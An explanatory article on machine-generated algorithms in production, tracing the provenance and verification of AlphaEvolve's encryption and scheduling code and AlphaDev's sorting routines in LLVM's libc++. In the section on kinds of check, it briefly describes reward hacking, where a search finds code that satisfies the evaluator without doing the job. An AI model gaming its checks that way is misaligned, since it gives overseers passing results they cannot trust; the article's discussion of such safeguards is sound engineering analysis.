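# Machine-generated algorithms in production: tracing their origin and checking that they are correct

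## How AI systems produce algorithms, and what there is to trace and check

An algorithm is a fixed procedure for computing something, such as sorting a list or deciding which machine in a data center takes the next job. Until recently, people wrote nearly all the algorithms in everyday use by hand, and a programmer who wanted to understand a piece of code could usually read the comments or ask its author why it was written that way. Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now write a growing share of algorithms. A machine-generated algorithm is a program, a heuristic (a rule of thumb that doesn't guarantee the best answer) or a circuit description that an AI system produced, whether or not people edited it afterwards.

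Some of this code already runs where a fault would matter. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025), which announced the system of the same name, reports that a job-scheduling rule the system found had already been running in Google's data centers for more than a year.

### The search loop

AlphaEvolve works by search. A language model proposes programs, and an ordinary program, the evaluator, runs and scores each one. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), which describes the system's use on mathematical problems, compares the process to natural selection, in which the model "mutates" the better programs found so far and the evaluator, normally supplied by the user, measures their fitness.

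In one example, *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs*, Gorantala, Tong and colleagues (2026) tried to speed up fully homomorphic encryption, a technique for computing on data while it stays encrypted, on TPUs, Google's own AI chips. They began by writing instructions for the model covering the cryptographic method, the chip's layout and some optimizations worth trying. They also supplied a well-tuned existing program as the starting point and built the evaluator.

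From there the system repeated the same steps. It drew earlier programs from a database, put them into a prompt and had the language model write a changed version, which it compiled and ran on a real chip. It discarded candidates that failed the correctness or security tests and scored the rest by their negative running time, so that faster code scored higher. It then added good candidates to the database and gave the model measurements of where the chip had lost time, and the next round built on both. Ranking by score alone would soon fill the database with near-copies of the current winner, so systems of this kind also protect variety, for instance by evolving several separate populations side by side.

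The run used 100 chips and took less than a day. It cut the time for the main operation of one encryption scheme from 10 milliseconds to 4. The largest single gain came from deleting a step that converted certain numbers to 8-bit integers before multiplying them. This conversion took up nearly half of the remaining running time. It was unnecessary because those numbers always lie between 0 and 255, and the 16-bit format that already held them can represent every whole number in that range exactly.

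*Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of how specialists work with AlphaEvolve, describes many months of effort in which they discovered constraints they had not known they needed to state, and adjusted the scoring until the search moved towards valid solutions. Much of the human knowledge in the result is therefore in the evaluator, which makes it an important part of provenance, the record of where a piece of software or hardware design came from and how it was made. For machine-generated code, a full record, or generation record, would hold the model and its version, the prompt, the earlier candidates, the evaluator, the scores and the name of the human reviewer. A search loop produces most of this automatically, because it needs its database to run.

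Outsiders may not get to see it. *CodeEvolve* (2025) presents an open-source system of the same type, built partly so that others can inspect and repeat its searches. It matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on 5 of 9 benchmark problems. Its developers used the scores Google had reported for AlphaEvolve, but ran two open rivals themselves under equal budgets.

### How a coding assistant differs

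Most machine-written code comes from a developer asking an assistant for a function or a bug fix, rather than from such a search. The developer then decides whether the result is good enough. No numerical score determines the outcome, and often nobody has written a specification, an exact statement of what the program must do, to check the code against. The requirements are partly what the developer has in mind and partly what is covered by any tests the project has.

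The assistants have changed quickly. *When AI builds itself*, an essay from Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, describes the progression from chatbots whose snippets people pasted into an editor, to agents that edited whole files, to agents that run code themselves and hand hours of work to other agents. An agent that can run code can also carry out its own small search loop. Anthropic gives each new model a program that trains a small AI model, and asks it to make the program as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. The average speedup rose from about threefold in May 2025 to about 52-fold by April 2026, on a task where a skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold. The border between the two methods is therefore blurring, but a dedicated search system routinely stores its candidates and scores, while an assistant's session may leave only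 the finished code.

### Origin, correctness and responsibility

For any code in use, one can ask where it came from, whether it does what its makers claim, who reviewed it, and who is responsible if it fails.

An algorithm can have a clear origin and a named person responsible for it and still be wrong. Suppose a model writes a function to find the midpoint of two 32-bit integers by adding them and halving the sum. The company records the prompt, the model version and the date, and an engineer reads the function and approves it under her own name. A 32-bit integer can go no higher than 2,147,483,647, and in many programming languages a larger sum wraps around to a negative number. In those languages, given 1,500,000,000 twice, the function returns −647,483,648 instead of 1,500,000,000.

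People made this famous mistake long before language models did. Joshua Bloch, who wrote the binary search routine in Java's standard library, reported in 2006 that his code had contained the same bug for about nine years. Everybody knew where the routine came from and who had written it.

Conversely, a company's code could contain a correct midpoint function, complete with a proof, but no record of who or what wrote it. The company could trust the function's arithmetic, but it couldn't tell whether the license allows it to use the function or whether to trust the next update from the same source. It would also have no one to contact when something around the function breaks.

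### Kinds of check, from weak to strong

A benchmark measures performance, typically speed, on a chosen set of tasks. A benchmark of the midpoint function would correctly show that the function is fast. But if the benchmark never checks whether the answers are correct, a function that always returned zero would score even better.

A test suite is a collection of inputs with known correct outputs. It catches many mistakes, but which ones it catches depends entirely on the choice of inputs. The algorithm here would pass a suite of twenty pairs of small numbers.

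An exhaustive test tries every possible input. For two 8-bit numbers there are 65,536 pairs, and a computer can test them all almost instantly and find the bug. For two 32-bit numbers there are about 18 billion billion pairs, which would take about 585 years at a billion tests per second.

A proof shows by reasoning that a program meets its specification for every input. In a machine-checked proof, a small trusted program has verified each step, so a reader can rely on the result without following the argument. Equivalence checking is a useful special case that proves two programs or circuits give the same output for every input, so an engineer can replace old code with new without changing its behavior. Somebody still has to write the specification and decide, for example, whether the midpoint of −3 and 0, which is −1.5, rounds up or down. If that choice is wrong, a program can be proved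 to meet the specification and still give the wrong answer. The result also depends on the proof checker and the hardware being correct, and these, together with the specification, are called the trusted base.

Gorantala and colleagues used all of these kinds of check in their encryption work. They scored candidates on running time, which is a benchmark, but each candidate first had to pass tests that encrypted random inputs, computed on them, decrypted the results and compared them with the expected answers. For one scheme the evaluator also tried every value of the small lookup tables involved, which is easy with 3-bit tables. This check was exhaustive over the table values but not over the random keys and encrypted inputs, which are far too numerous. For the other scheme the team kept a hidden set of inputs and expected outputs. They gave "reward hacking" as one reason for such strictness,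 because a search for high-scoring code may find code that satisfies the evaluator without doing the job.

The team had no proof that the new code was equivalent to the old. They wrote that an automatic equivalence check would reduce the need for human review, but that this is an unsolved research problem for code of this kind. A programmer therefore reads the winning program before merging it into the library. Even a perfect check that the outputs match would miss side channels, such as small differences in running time, through which cryptographic code can leak secrets while giving correct answers. The team named this danger as a reason to begin with a technique in which the data stays encrypted throughout.

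The value of these checks to an outsider comes from their independence, meaning that someone other than the producer can repeat the test or proof without trusting the producer. A company's statement that its code passed internal tests is weaker evidence, however good the tests were.

### Supply chains, hashes and signatures

Separate tools exist for tracing an algorithm's origin. The software supply chain is all the code, tools, people and services that a finished program depends on. In the encryption example, it includes the profiler that timed the candidates and the compiler, which puts every program through hundreds of transformations that engineers cannot easily inspect. The language model and the evaluator now belong in it too.

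A cryptographic hash is a short string of characters that a standard formula computes from a file. Changing a single character of the file changes the hash. With a sound formula, nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same hash, so matching hashes show that two files are identical. A digital signature is a number that the holder of a secret key computes from a file. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the keyholder signed exactly that file. An attestation is a signed statement about a file, such as which source code and build service produced it.

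None of this shows whether an algorithm is correct. The faulty midpoint function has a valid hash, and its makers can sign it. A signature also identifies a key, not a person, so anyone who steals the key can sign too.

### Why machine-written code strains ordinary practice

The most obvious difficulty is the volume of code. According to Business Standard's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*, Anthropic stated in its filing for a stock market listing that Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to its code in September 2026. The daily volume of code per engineer in the third quarter was more than 45 times the 2024 average. Anthropic had put Claude's share of merged code at over 80% in May, and in the low single digits before February 2025. Infobae's *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026) pointed out that Anthropic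 did not define a "contribution" or disclose how much of the code goes into production without human changes, and that it acknowledged that no third party had verified several of its operating metrics.

AI generated 25% of Google's new code in October 2024, 50% in autumn 2025 and 75% in April 2026, with human developers reviewing the output, according to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written*. By October 2026 Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, was calling the figure "meaningless" because AI now influences every part of the code the company touches, Hindustan Times' *Sundar Pichai says AI now influences almost all code at Google* reported. Google DeepMind's October safety report on its Gemini 4 Argon model gives a more informative number. AI wrote over 75% of the laboratory's production code, but about 88% of changes still needed human work, and a person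 checked every change before release, according to the summary in *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ. Собственный отчёт компании не видит ускорения* (2026). The share of changes that engineers delegated entirely to agents rose from 7.5% in April to 11.9% in September.

OpenAI has published no comparable company-wide figure. Fortune (2026) reported that one of its researchers, who posts as Roon, claimed in January to no longer write any code by hand. The share is much lower outside the laboratories. *AI-generated merged code holds steady at ~30%*, DX's survey of more than 500 organizations, reports a share of about 30% for early 2026, based on developers' own estimates.

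Human review has to keep pace with the volume of generated code, but people read no faster than before. Boris Cherny, an engineer at Anthropic, reported shipping 22 changes one day and 27 the day before, all written by Claude. Anthropic expects human review to become the bottleneck and has put an automated Claude reviewer in front of its codebase. In a retrospective test, that reviewer would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind past incidents on the company's website, which is a real gain but leaves two thirds uncaught. A model that reviews code from a closely related model is also not a strictly independent check, since the two may share blind spots. Pichai reported a one-third drop in rollbacks, the cases in which developers restore an earlier version after a problem. This is some evidence that quality has held up, but a rollback happens only when somebody notices the problem.

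The record of where code came from also becomes less complete as volume grows. Amplifying (2026), a research site, counted about 514,000 public pull requests (proposed changes to a codebase) with Claude Code's marker in one week of August 2026, up from 7,700 a week the previous September. The true number is higher because squash merges, a common way to tidy a project's history, combine a series of changes into one and remove the markers.

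Another difficulty is that machine-generated code has no author who can explain it. Deleting the conversion from the encryption program is safe because of a fact about the numbers that reach that step, but that fact need not appear in the shortened code. Gorantala and colleagues worked out the reason and wrote it down. If they had merged the faster version without doing so, an engineer who later changed the range of those numbers would have had no warning. Engineers can ask a model to explain its code afterwards, but somebody has to check the explanation too.

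Finally, the same prompt may produce different code each time. A language model normally chooses each next fragment of text partly at random, and in a search loop the differences compound because every round builds on the results of earlier ones. With conventional software, a company can confirm that a program came from particular source code by compiling that source again with the same tools and comparing hashes, provided the build is set up to give identical output. Rerunning a prompt usually doesn't allow this comparison, even before the supplier updates or withdraws the model. Fixed random settings and openly available models make results easier to reproduce. Otherwise, a company that wants to know later what it deployed has to keep the code and the record of the run that produced it.

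## AlphaDev's sorting routines in the C++ standard library

A few short routines for sorting three, four or five numbers were among the earliest machine-generated algorithms to reach software in general use. AlphaDev, a Google DeepMind system, found them, and in April 2022 they entered libc++, the C++ standard library of the open-source LLVM project. In *Faster sorting algorithms discovered using deep reinforcement learning*, Mankowitz, Michi and colleagues (2023) estimate that computers run them trillions of times a day. The code and the LLVM developers' review discussion are public.

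Small sorting routines matter because a program that sorts a long list usually splits it repeatedly until each piece holds only a few items, then sorts each piece with one of these routines. It may call them many thousands of times to sort one long list.

### A game played with processor instructions

AlphaDev extends AlphaZero, DeepMind's earlier program for chess, Go and shogi, and is not a language model. Like AlphaZero, it pairs a neural network with a search through possible moves and improves by reinforcement learning, which means training on rewards. Its game is to build a program in assembly language, the written form of a processor's instructions. Each move adds one instruction, which may copy a value, compare two values, or copy a value only if the last comparison gave a certain result (a conditional move).

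After each move, the evaluator runs the unfinished program on a set of test lists and rewards correct output and low latency (short running time). For routines that sort a fixed number of items, the team used instruction count in place of latency because the two were almost perfectly correlated. This correlation did not hold for programs with branches, which are points where the processor jumps to different code depending on a result. For a routine that handles up to five items, the correlation was −0.68, meaning that shorter programs tended to be slower, so the team trained on measured latency instead. Training took at most two days.

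The human benchmark was the sorting network, a fixed series of compare-and-swap steps. Sorting three items takes three steps, four items take five, and five items take nine. *Changing std::sort at Google's Scale and Beyond* (Kutenin, 2022) counts four instructions per step on x86, the processor family in most PCs and servers, plus one to load each item from memory and one to store it back. Sorting three items therefore takes 12 + 3 + 3 = 18 instructions.

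| Items | Instructions, sorting network | Instructions, AlphaDev's shortest | Possible orderings, ties included |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 18 | 17 | 13 |
| 4 | 28 | 28 | 75 |
| 5 | 46 | 42 | 541 |

### The swap move

Most of the saving comes from one trick, which the team calls the swap move. Take three values A, B and C. The network's first step compares B and C and swaps them if necessary, so from then on B is at most C. The remaining two steps must produce:

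- lowest: min(A, B, C)
- middle: max(min(A, C), B)
- highest: max(A, C)

Since B is at most C, min(A, B, C) is the same as min(A, B). The ordinary network finds the smaller of A and C, then copies it to a spare register (one of the processor's few fast storage slots) before comparing it with B. The shorter version doesn't need this copy because A is still in its original register, and one conditional move replaces it with B if B is smaller.

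The trick is safe only after the first step. Given 2, 3, 1, that step swaps the last two values, so A is 2, B is 1 and C is 3, and the formulas give 1, 2, 3. Without the swap, B is 3 and C is 1, and the formulas give 2, 3, 2, which is out of order and missing the 1.

The trick can be used in three places when sorting five items, which cuts the routine from 46 instructions to 43. AlphaDev also found a 42-instruction version, but the team put the 43-instruction one into the library because it translated into more efficient C++. The four-item routine has no place for the trick. Its library version is an ordinary five-step sorting network written without branches.

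### Why thirteen tests are enough

These programs do no arithmetic and contain no fixed numbers. They only compare their inputs with one another and move them, so their behavior depends only on the relative order of the input values. Such a program treats 30, 10, 20 exactly as it treats 900, −5, 7, because in both lists the largest value comes first and the smallest second.

Three items have 13 possible orderings. In 6 of them all the values differ, in 6 two values are equal and the third is larger or smaller, and in 1 all three are equal. A program that handles one example of each ordering correctly is correct for every input. Testing every triple of 32-bit integers would take about 2.5 trillion years at a billion triples a second.

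AlphaDev's evaluator ran each candidate on every possible ordering of the inputs, so the reward for correctness was based on a complete check. The team also published the assembly code with exhaustive tests, which outsiders can rerun without trusting DeepMind. For larger programs, this level of certainty usually requires a machine-checked proof.

*Synthesis of Sorting Kernels* (Ullrich and Hack, 2024), which describes a rival search, argues that testing the 6 orderings without ties is enough for its programs. A program for two items shows a gap in this argument. The program sets a spare register to 0. If the first item is smaller, it copies that item into the spare register. If the first item is larger, it copies the second item into the spare register and then overwrites the second item with the first. Finally, it copies the spare register over the first item. This sorts any two different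 numbers, but it turns 5 and 5 into 0 and 5, because neither condition holds and the spare register still contains 0. The paper's three-item routine handles ties correctly, but a test without ties can't establish that.

Another shortcut is the zero-one principle, a classical theorem that a sorting network sorts every list if it sorts every list of zeros and ones. The theorem holds for networks built from whole compare-and-swap steps, but AlphaDev could use comparisons and conditional moves separately. In their supplement, Mankowitz and colleagues give a 26-instruction program that sorts all 16 lists of four zeros and ones but fails on 4, 3, 2, 1. They then prove that the shortcut is valid under a restriction on the conditional moves. This let them search for routines that sort up to eight items, the size at which the full list of orderings reaches 545,835.

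Even the complete check is valid only if the values have a consistent order. Floating-point numbers include NaN ("not a number"), the result of operations such as 0/0, which can break this order because any less-than comparison with it is false. C++ leaves the behavior of its sort function undefined for lists without a consistent order. The check also covers the published assembly, not the C++ version that the team wrote for LLVM, which each compiler translates into its own instructions. Confidence in the library's version therefore rests on LLVM's review and tests.

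### The review, January to April 2022

Marco Gelmi (2022) proposed the change on LLVM's public review site on January 24, 2022, in *Introduce branchless sorting functions for sort3, sort4 and sort5*. He wrote in the description that the functions "have been generated using Reinforcement Learning" and gave benchmark results for three types of processor. He did not name AlphaDev or explain how the search worked, and the reviewers did not ask, treating the code like any other contribution.

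The first objection came 22 minutes later. A reviewer called `__magic_swap`, the name of the C++ function containing the swap move, "a really bad name". It became `__partially_sorted_swap`, with a comment directly above the code stating that two of the function's three inputs must already be in order. Gorantala and colleagues had to work out and write down this kind of fact for their encryption code.

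Much of the remaining discussion was about when the new code should run. C++ lets a programmer supply a comparison function, for instance to sort record numbers by looking up each record's price. The old routines stop comparing as soon as the order is clear, while the new ones always make every comparison, which is wasteful if each comparison is slow. In Gelmi's test of a type that holds either an integer or nothing, the new code took about 14% longer to sort lists of four on ARM processors. Louis Dionne, libc++'s maintainer, suggested using the new code only with simple comparisons, such as the standard less-than. Gelmi did so, and Dionne approved the change on April 6, calling it "a no-brainer" now that it was more conservative.

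The limit also avoided a problem that Kutenin describes. When a comparison looks at only part of each record, records that count as equal may end up in any order, and a new algorithm may order them differently. Both orders are correct, but other software may rely on the old one. When Google prepared to replace its main sorting algorithm, it found a couple of thousand tests that depended on the order of equal items, and fixing them took about a year. Sorting integers with an ordinary less-than comparison cannot cause this problem, because equal integers are interchangeable.

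Reviewers also found weaknesses in LLVM's tests. One noticed that Gelmi's draft made needless copies of the comparison function. LLVM already had a test for this mistake, but the test passed because it sorted pointers and the new code ran only on numbers. Dionne then looked at the general sorting tests and wrote that they "might be lacking quite a bit".

Those tests checked only that the output was in order. A function that overwrote every item with zero would pass, and so would the faulty two-item program above, since 0, 5 is in ascending order. A full specification of sorting also requires the output to be a permutation of the input, containing the same values the same number of times. Gelmi added this check and tests on other kinds of data, which help catch mistakes in the library's sorting code regardless of who wrote it.

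The contribution carries Gelmi's name and DeepMind e-mail address, at his request. The public record therefore named a responsible person and disclosed that a machine had produced the routines, but it held almost nothing else that belongs in a generation record. In April 2022, Kutenin worked out the swap move from the code and could only guess that this was what the patch's description meant by reinforcement learning. The Nature paper, which explains the method and lists Gelmi as an author, appeared on June 7, 2023, 14 months after the patch was approved. AlphaDev's own code remained private, so outsiders could check its results but not rerun its search.

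### How much faster, and how new

Mankowitz and colleagues report gains of up to 70% for lists of five items and about 1.7% for lists of more than 250,000. In their supplement, the benchmark time for five 32-bit integers on an Intel Skylake processor fell from 6.79 to 1.98 nanoseconds. The supplement's results for 262,144 items ranged from 2.8% faster for 64-bit integers on an AMD chip to 1.2% slower for floating-point numbers on the Intel chip. The small routines do only a small part of the work in a long sort, which limits how much time they can save.

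Kutenin attributes most of the large speedup on short lists to replacing libc++'s branch-heavy sorting routines with ones that have no branches. A modern processor predicts which way a branch will go and starts work on that path, but must discard that work if the prediction is wrong, as it often is with random data. The instruction removed by the swap move contributes little to the speedup because it is a copy between registers, which current processors handle in almost no time.

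This way of removing branches predates AlphaDev. In *Applying Sorting Networks to Synthesize Optimized Sorting Libraries*, Codish, Cruz-Filipe and colleagues (2015) used branch-free sorting networks to sort the short sublists that quicksort, a standard method for long lists, produces, and they measured significant speedups. DeepMind's announcement, *AlphaDev discovers faster sorting algorithms* (Mankowitz and Michi, 2023), nevertheless included the line "New algorithms will transform the foundations of computing".

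Independent programmers tested the claims within weeks. Neri (2023), in *Shorter and faster than Sort3AlphaDev*, wrote a plain C++ routine for three items that ran 6% to 29% faster than AlphaDev's, depending on the compiler and processor, although recent compilers turn it into 18 instructions. Justine Tunney (2023), in *Understanding DeepMind's Sorting Algorithm*, translated the library's routines into C and added them to her own sorting function, which slowed it from 275 to 255 megabytes a second on her computer. Aly, Jensen and ElAarag (2025), in *Improving Merge Sort and Quick Sort Performance by Utilizing Alphadev's Sorting Networks*, report a 1.5-fold speedup on already sorted lists, but over classical quicksort, so the figure doesn't separate AlphaDev's contribution from that of small sorting routines in general.

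Neri also refuted a claim of optimality. Mankowitz and colleagues had written that a brute-force search of about 10^32 programs, which took more than three days, proved that no program for sorting three items has fewer than 17 instructions. Neri produced one with 14, which contains a loop, and another with 15 and no branches, which uses the results of its comparisons to find a position in a small table. Both use techniques that AlphaDev's rules excluded. Within those rules, the original claim appears to hold. Ullrich and Hack's search also found nothing shorter, after adding the six load and store instructions that they leave out.

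On an ordinary computer, Ullrich and Hack's search took 97 milliseconds to find a routine for sorting three items, compared with the six minutes DeepMind reported for AlphaDev. It could also list all 5,602 shortest programs in their setting, so anyone could time them and pick the fastest. For four items, a two-week exhaustive search proved that no routine can be shorter than AlphaDev's 28 instructions under the same rules.

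The critics are right that the library gained mainly from a known technique its maintainers had been slow to adopt. The swap move is a small discovery, but an automatic search made it without an example program to start from. AlphaDev also found a more original design for lists of varying length, which sorts the first three items and then inserts the fourth if there is one. The change to libc++ did not include this design.

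### A hash function and a decoder

DeepMind also used AlphaDev on a hash function in Abseil, Google's open-source C++ library. The function turns a piece of data, the key, into a number that a program uses to decide where to store the data and to find it again quickly. Two keys that receive the same number collide, which slows the program down. For keys of 9 to 16 bytes, the new version uses one multiplication and a rotation of the bits instead of two multiplications.

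This hash function can't be checked on a short list of inputs like the 13 orderings. It uses multiplication, so its result depends on the actual values, and there are about 3.4 × 10^38 keys of 16 bytes alone. There are also no right answers to compare its results with. Some keys must collide because there are far more keys than 64-bit numbers, and a good hash function rarely produces collisions on the keys that people use. Google's engineers ran the candidate through SMHasher, a public collection of tests for common weaknesses, and it came close to passing. They also found that it spread the keys of real workloads well, and they put it into production and kept it there.

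The evidence for the Abseil hash function is a record of good performance. It is weak evidence about keys that nobody tested, including keys that an attacker picks to slow a server down. A different design, in which the program draws secret random numbers at the start and uses them in the calculation, can give a stronger guarantee. For some functions of this type, mathematicians have proved that any two different keys are very unlikely to collide, even if an attacker chooses them.

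Mankowitz and colleagues also describe AlphaDev's decoder for VarInt, a format that stores small numbers in fewer bytes. Each byte carries seven bits of the number, and the top bit shows whether another byte follows. The number 300 becomes two bytes with the values 172 and 2. To decode them, a program subtracts 128 from the first byte to clear its top bit, which leaves 44, and then adds 2 × 128. The usual method takes one instruction to test the top bit and another to clear it. AlphaDev's version does both with a single addition of −128, and the whole decoder ran about three times as fast as the human benchmark.

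The reward for correctness was based on 80 pairs of inputs and expected outputs, chosen to cover common uses, so a program could pass all 80 and still fail on other inputs. Unlike the hash function, though, a decoder has one correct output for each input, and this one reads at most five bytes. That makes about 1.1 trillion possible inputs. Trying them all on every candidate during a search would take too long, but a computer that tests a billion a second could check the winning program on all of them in about 18 minutes.

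### The sorting code after 2022

The routines were still in libc++ in August 2024, when Nikolas Klauser, the reviewer who had objected to the name `__magic_swap`, proposed a tidier version in *Simplify the implementation of std::sort a bit* (Klauser, 2024). His patch merged the branch-free functions with the older ones under shared names and did not change the arithmetic of the swap move. By then, the condition that Dionne and Gelmi had agreed on (plain numbers with a simple comparison) also determined when libc++ used a newer branch-free method for splitting long lists.

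Neither the old lines in the patch nor the new ones mention reinforcement learning or AlphaDev. The comment about the two inputs that must already be in order is still there, so a programmer changing the function can see what it relies on. Gelmi stated the function's origin in the 2022 review, which is on a site that LLVM has since retired and keeps as an archive.

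## A job-scheduling rule in Google's data centers

The rule that AlphaEvolve found for Google's data centers helps decide which of many suitable machines should run the next job. As with AlphaDev's hash function, there are no right answers to check it against. Google has published the formula, which is only a few lines long, but very little of the record behind it.

### How Borg places a job

A system called Borg manages Google's machines in groups called cells, with a median size of about 10,000 machines. *Large-scale cluster management at Google with Borg* (Verma, Pedrosa and colleagues, 2015) describes the two steps Borg uses to place work. First it finds the feasible machines, those that meet the job's constraints (such as a certain processor type) and have enough resources. It counts resources held by lower-priority jobs as available, because it can evict those jobs. Then it scores the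 feasible machines and picks the best. The score depends partly on how many jobs Borg would have to evict, whether the machine already holds the program's files, and how well the job fits.

A poor fit between jobs and machines can strand resources. If jobs have taken every CPU on a machine but left 48 GiB of memory free, that memory is useless until one of those jobs ends, because nearly every new job needs CPU too.

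Borg's first scoring method spread jobs across the machines. This left each machine some headroom for sudden load, but large jobs were hard to fit on any one machine. Best fit instead fills machines as tightly as possible, which keeps some of them empty for large jobs but hurts any job whose owner underestimated its needs. By 2015 Google was using a hybrid that aimed to reduce stranding and packed jobs 3% to 5% more efficiently than best fit. AlphaEvolve later started its search from the rule then in production, which Google has not published.

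### The formula, with numbers

AlphaEvolve's rule considers only CPU and memory. Let c be the share of a machine's free CPU that the job would use, and m the share of its free memory. Then:

score = −(c + m + m/c + c/m)

Every score is negative, and the best is the one closest to zero. Here is how a job that needs 4 CPUs and 16 GiB scores on five machines:

| Free on the machine | c | m | Score | Left after placing the job |
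|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 CPUs, 32 GiB | 0.5 | 0.5 | −3.0 | 4 CPUs, 16 GiB |
| 5 CPUs, 64 GiB | 0.8 | 0.25 | −4.56 | 1 CPU, 48 GiB |
| 40 CPUs, 160 GiB | 0.1 | 0.1 | −2.2 | 36 CPUs, 144 GiB |
| 4 CPUs, 16 GiB | 1 | 1 | −4.0 | nothing |
| 40 CPUs, 80 GiB | 0.1 | 0.2 | −2.8 | 36 CPUs, 64 GiB |

The terms m/c and c/m measure balance. Their sum is 2 when c equals m and greater otherwise. On the machine with 5 CPUs and 64 GiB, c/m alone is 3.2. Placing the job there would leave only one CPU to use the remaining 48 GiB of memory, nearly stranding it.

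The best balance depends on the job. A job that needs 1 CPU and 16 GiB scores −2.5 on that same machine, but about −4.9 on the machine with 8 CPUs and −4.4 on the one with 40 CPUs and 160 GiB. The rule therefore steers memory-heavy jobs towards machines with a lot of free memory relative to their free CPUs.

The terms c and m lower the score as the job takes up more of the machine, so among balanced fits the emptier machine scores higher. An exact fit, which would strand nothing, scores only −4. An emptier machine can even outscore a better-balanced one, as in the last row, which scores −2.8 against −3.0 in the first. This is surprising in a rule meant to prevent stranding, and Google has not explained it. Perhaps Borg's other criteria already pack jobs tightly enough, or emptier machines give later jobs more ways to fit.

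The formula is undefined when a job requests no CPU or no memory, because it divides by zero. The published Python version would stop with an error. Borg is written in C++, where ordinary floating-point arithmetic would give every machine a score of minus infinity, so the rule could not rank them. If both requests were zero, the result would be NaN, the value that also breaks sorting. Borg may well filter out such requests or replace the zeros with a small number, but the published code does neither.

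The code also gives c and m misleading names, `cpu_residual` and `mem_residual`. A residual is normally what remains, but c and m are the shares that the job takes. A programmer who trusted the names would read the rule backwards, as favoring tight fits.

### What the formula does not reveal

Anyone can check this arithmetic, but not how Borg uses the result. Google DeepMind writes in its AlphaEvolve white paper that Borg combines the score with "other objectives", but does not give their weights. Those weights matter because the score has no lower limit. A job that needs 0.01 CPUs and 1 GiB scores about −25 on the machine with 8 CPUs and 32 GiB. Such requests are plausible, since Verma and colleagues found that 20% of lower-priority tasks asked for less than 0.1 of a CPU. A score of −25 could outweigh everything else if Borg simply adds its scores together, but it would hardly matter if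 Borg uses the fit only to break ties.

The meaning of "free" is also unclear. In 2015, when Borg placed production work, it calculated the room on a machine from what the jobs there had requested. For most other work, it used a lower estimate of what those jobs would actually use. A machine full of jobs that Borg may evict could count as full or as empty. If it counts as full, the formula divides by zero again.

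Google has not released the prompt used to generate the rule, the earlier candidates and their scores, or the simulator, and it has not named a reviewer. A model older than Gemini 2.0 probably wrote the rule. The white paper lists Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.0 Pro as the models behind AlphaEvolve, but it credits the rule to an early version of the system. The rule had been in production for over a year by May 2025, and Google announced Gemini 2.0 in December 2024.

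### From the simulator to the fleet

During the search, a simulator of Google's data centers scored each candidate rule on historical snapshots of jobs and machines. The team then compared the winner with the existing rule on more recent data that the search had not used, to guard against overfitting, in which a rule does well only on the data that shaped it. The new rule did better, and Google rolled it out to the entire fleet. Measurements after the rollout matched the simulator's results. On average, the rule recovers 0.7% of the fleet's computing resources, which would otherwise be stranded.

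That is the equivalent of 7 machines in every 1,000, which is less than the 3% to 5% gain from the earlier hybrid but still a large number of machines at Google's size. The agreement between simulator and fleet is the best evidence for the rule, because a simulated gain alone could come from errors in the simulator. However, Google made the measurement itself and has not published its method or how the gain varied between cells. The amount of stranding in a data center also changes with its workload, regardless of the rule. Outsiders could try the formula on the month of Borg records from May 2011 that Google released, but AlphaEvolve tailored it to much more recent jobs.

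### "Effectively correct by construction"

Google DeepMind describes the resulting decisions as "effectively correct by construction", because the rule only ranks machines that Borg has already found able to run the job. The argument is sound, since even a bad formula can't put a 16 GiB job on a machine with 8 GiB, or a job on the wrong type of processor. More generally, if trusted code does the safety checks and the machine-generated code has a narrow role, people don't need to prove much about the generated code.

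The guarantee covers less than the word "correct" suggests. If someone removed the minus sign by mistake, Borg would favor the worst-fitting machine in the table, the one with 5 CPUs and 64 GiB. Every decision would still be correct by construction, but stranded memory would slowly build up in the data center. The argument also doesn't cover a rule that fails to return a usable score, as this rule does when a request is zero.

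Some harm would also build up too gradually to be seen in any single decision. Verma and colleagues measured how jobs on the same machine slow one another down. Each added task raised the number of processor cycles its neighbors needed per instruction by about 0.3%, and a 10% rise in the machine's CPU use raised it by a little under 2%. These effects were small compared with ordinary differences between programs, and the savings from sharing machines still far outweighed the slowdown. But a rule that recovers stranded resources works by fitting in more work, and a simulator that only counts how many jobs fit would not measure the slowdown.

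A fault in the formula could also appear in every cell at once. Google keeps Borg's cells independent, partly so that an operator's mistake in one doesn't spread to the rest. Running the same formula in every cell weakens that protection. If the formula gave bad scores to a new kind of job, it would do so in every cell that received such jobs. Borg's design limits some of the damage, since running jobs continue even if a cell's central controller fails. A scheduler crash would stop new work from starting without taking down the services already running.

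### Readable code or a learned model

Google could instead have used deep reinforcement learning to train a neural network to choose machines. It said it preferred AlphaEvolve's code because it performed better, and because it was easier to interpret, debug, predict and deploy, which Google called essential for a mission-critical system. In the arithmetic above, a few divisions were enough to find the zero-request problem and to show that the formula favors emptier machines. Similar arithmetic wouldn't reveal how a network with thousands of parameters behaves. But being able to read the formula doesn't explain why it works on Google's jobs.

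*Solving virtual machine puzzles* (Worah and Maas, 2025) describes a learned model that Google runs inside Borg to predict how long each virtual machine (a simulated computer that a customer rents) will keep running. Borg uses the predictions to group virtual machines that should end at about the same time, so that whole physical machines become free. The model has run in production since early 2024 and has raised the share of empty machines by 2.3 to 9.2 percentage points.

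Learned models normally run on separate servers, but Borg would have had to schedule those servers, so a failure in them could have brought down the scheduler they depended on. The engineers instead compiled the model into the scheduler, where it was tested and rolled out like any other change. It typically answers in 9 microseconds. Since a learned model can be easy enough to deploy with some engineering, the stronger argument for readable code is that people can inspect it.

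### The same approach elsewhere at Google

Google has since used AlphaEvolve on other decisions that affect speed or cost but not results. For example, AlphaEvolve found a better way to choose the size of the blocks into which a chip divides the matrix multiplications used to train Google's Gemini models. The multiplication itself stayed the same, so Google again described it as correct by construction. Engineers collected real matrix shapes from users, gave half to the search and kept the other half for evaluation. The multiplication ran 23% faster on average, which cut Gemini's training time by 1%. By contrast, the chip circuit that AlphaEvolve altered needed separate verification because it does arithmetic itself.

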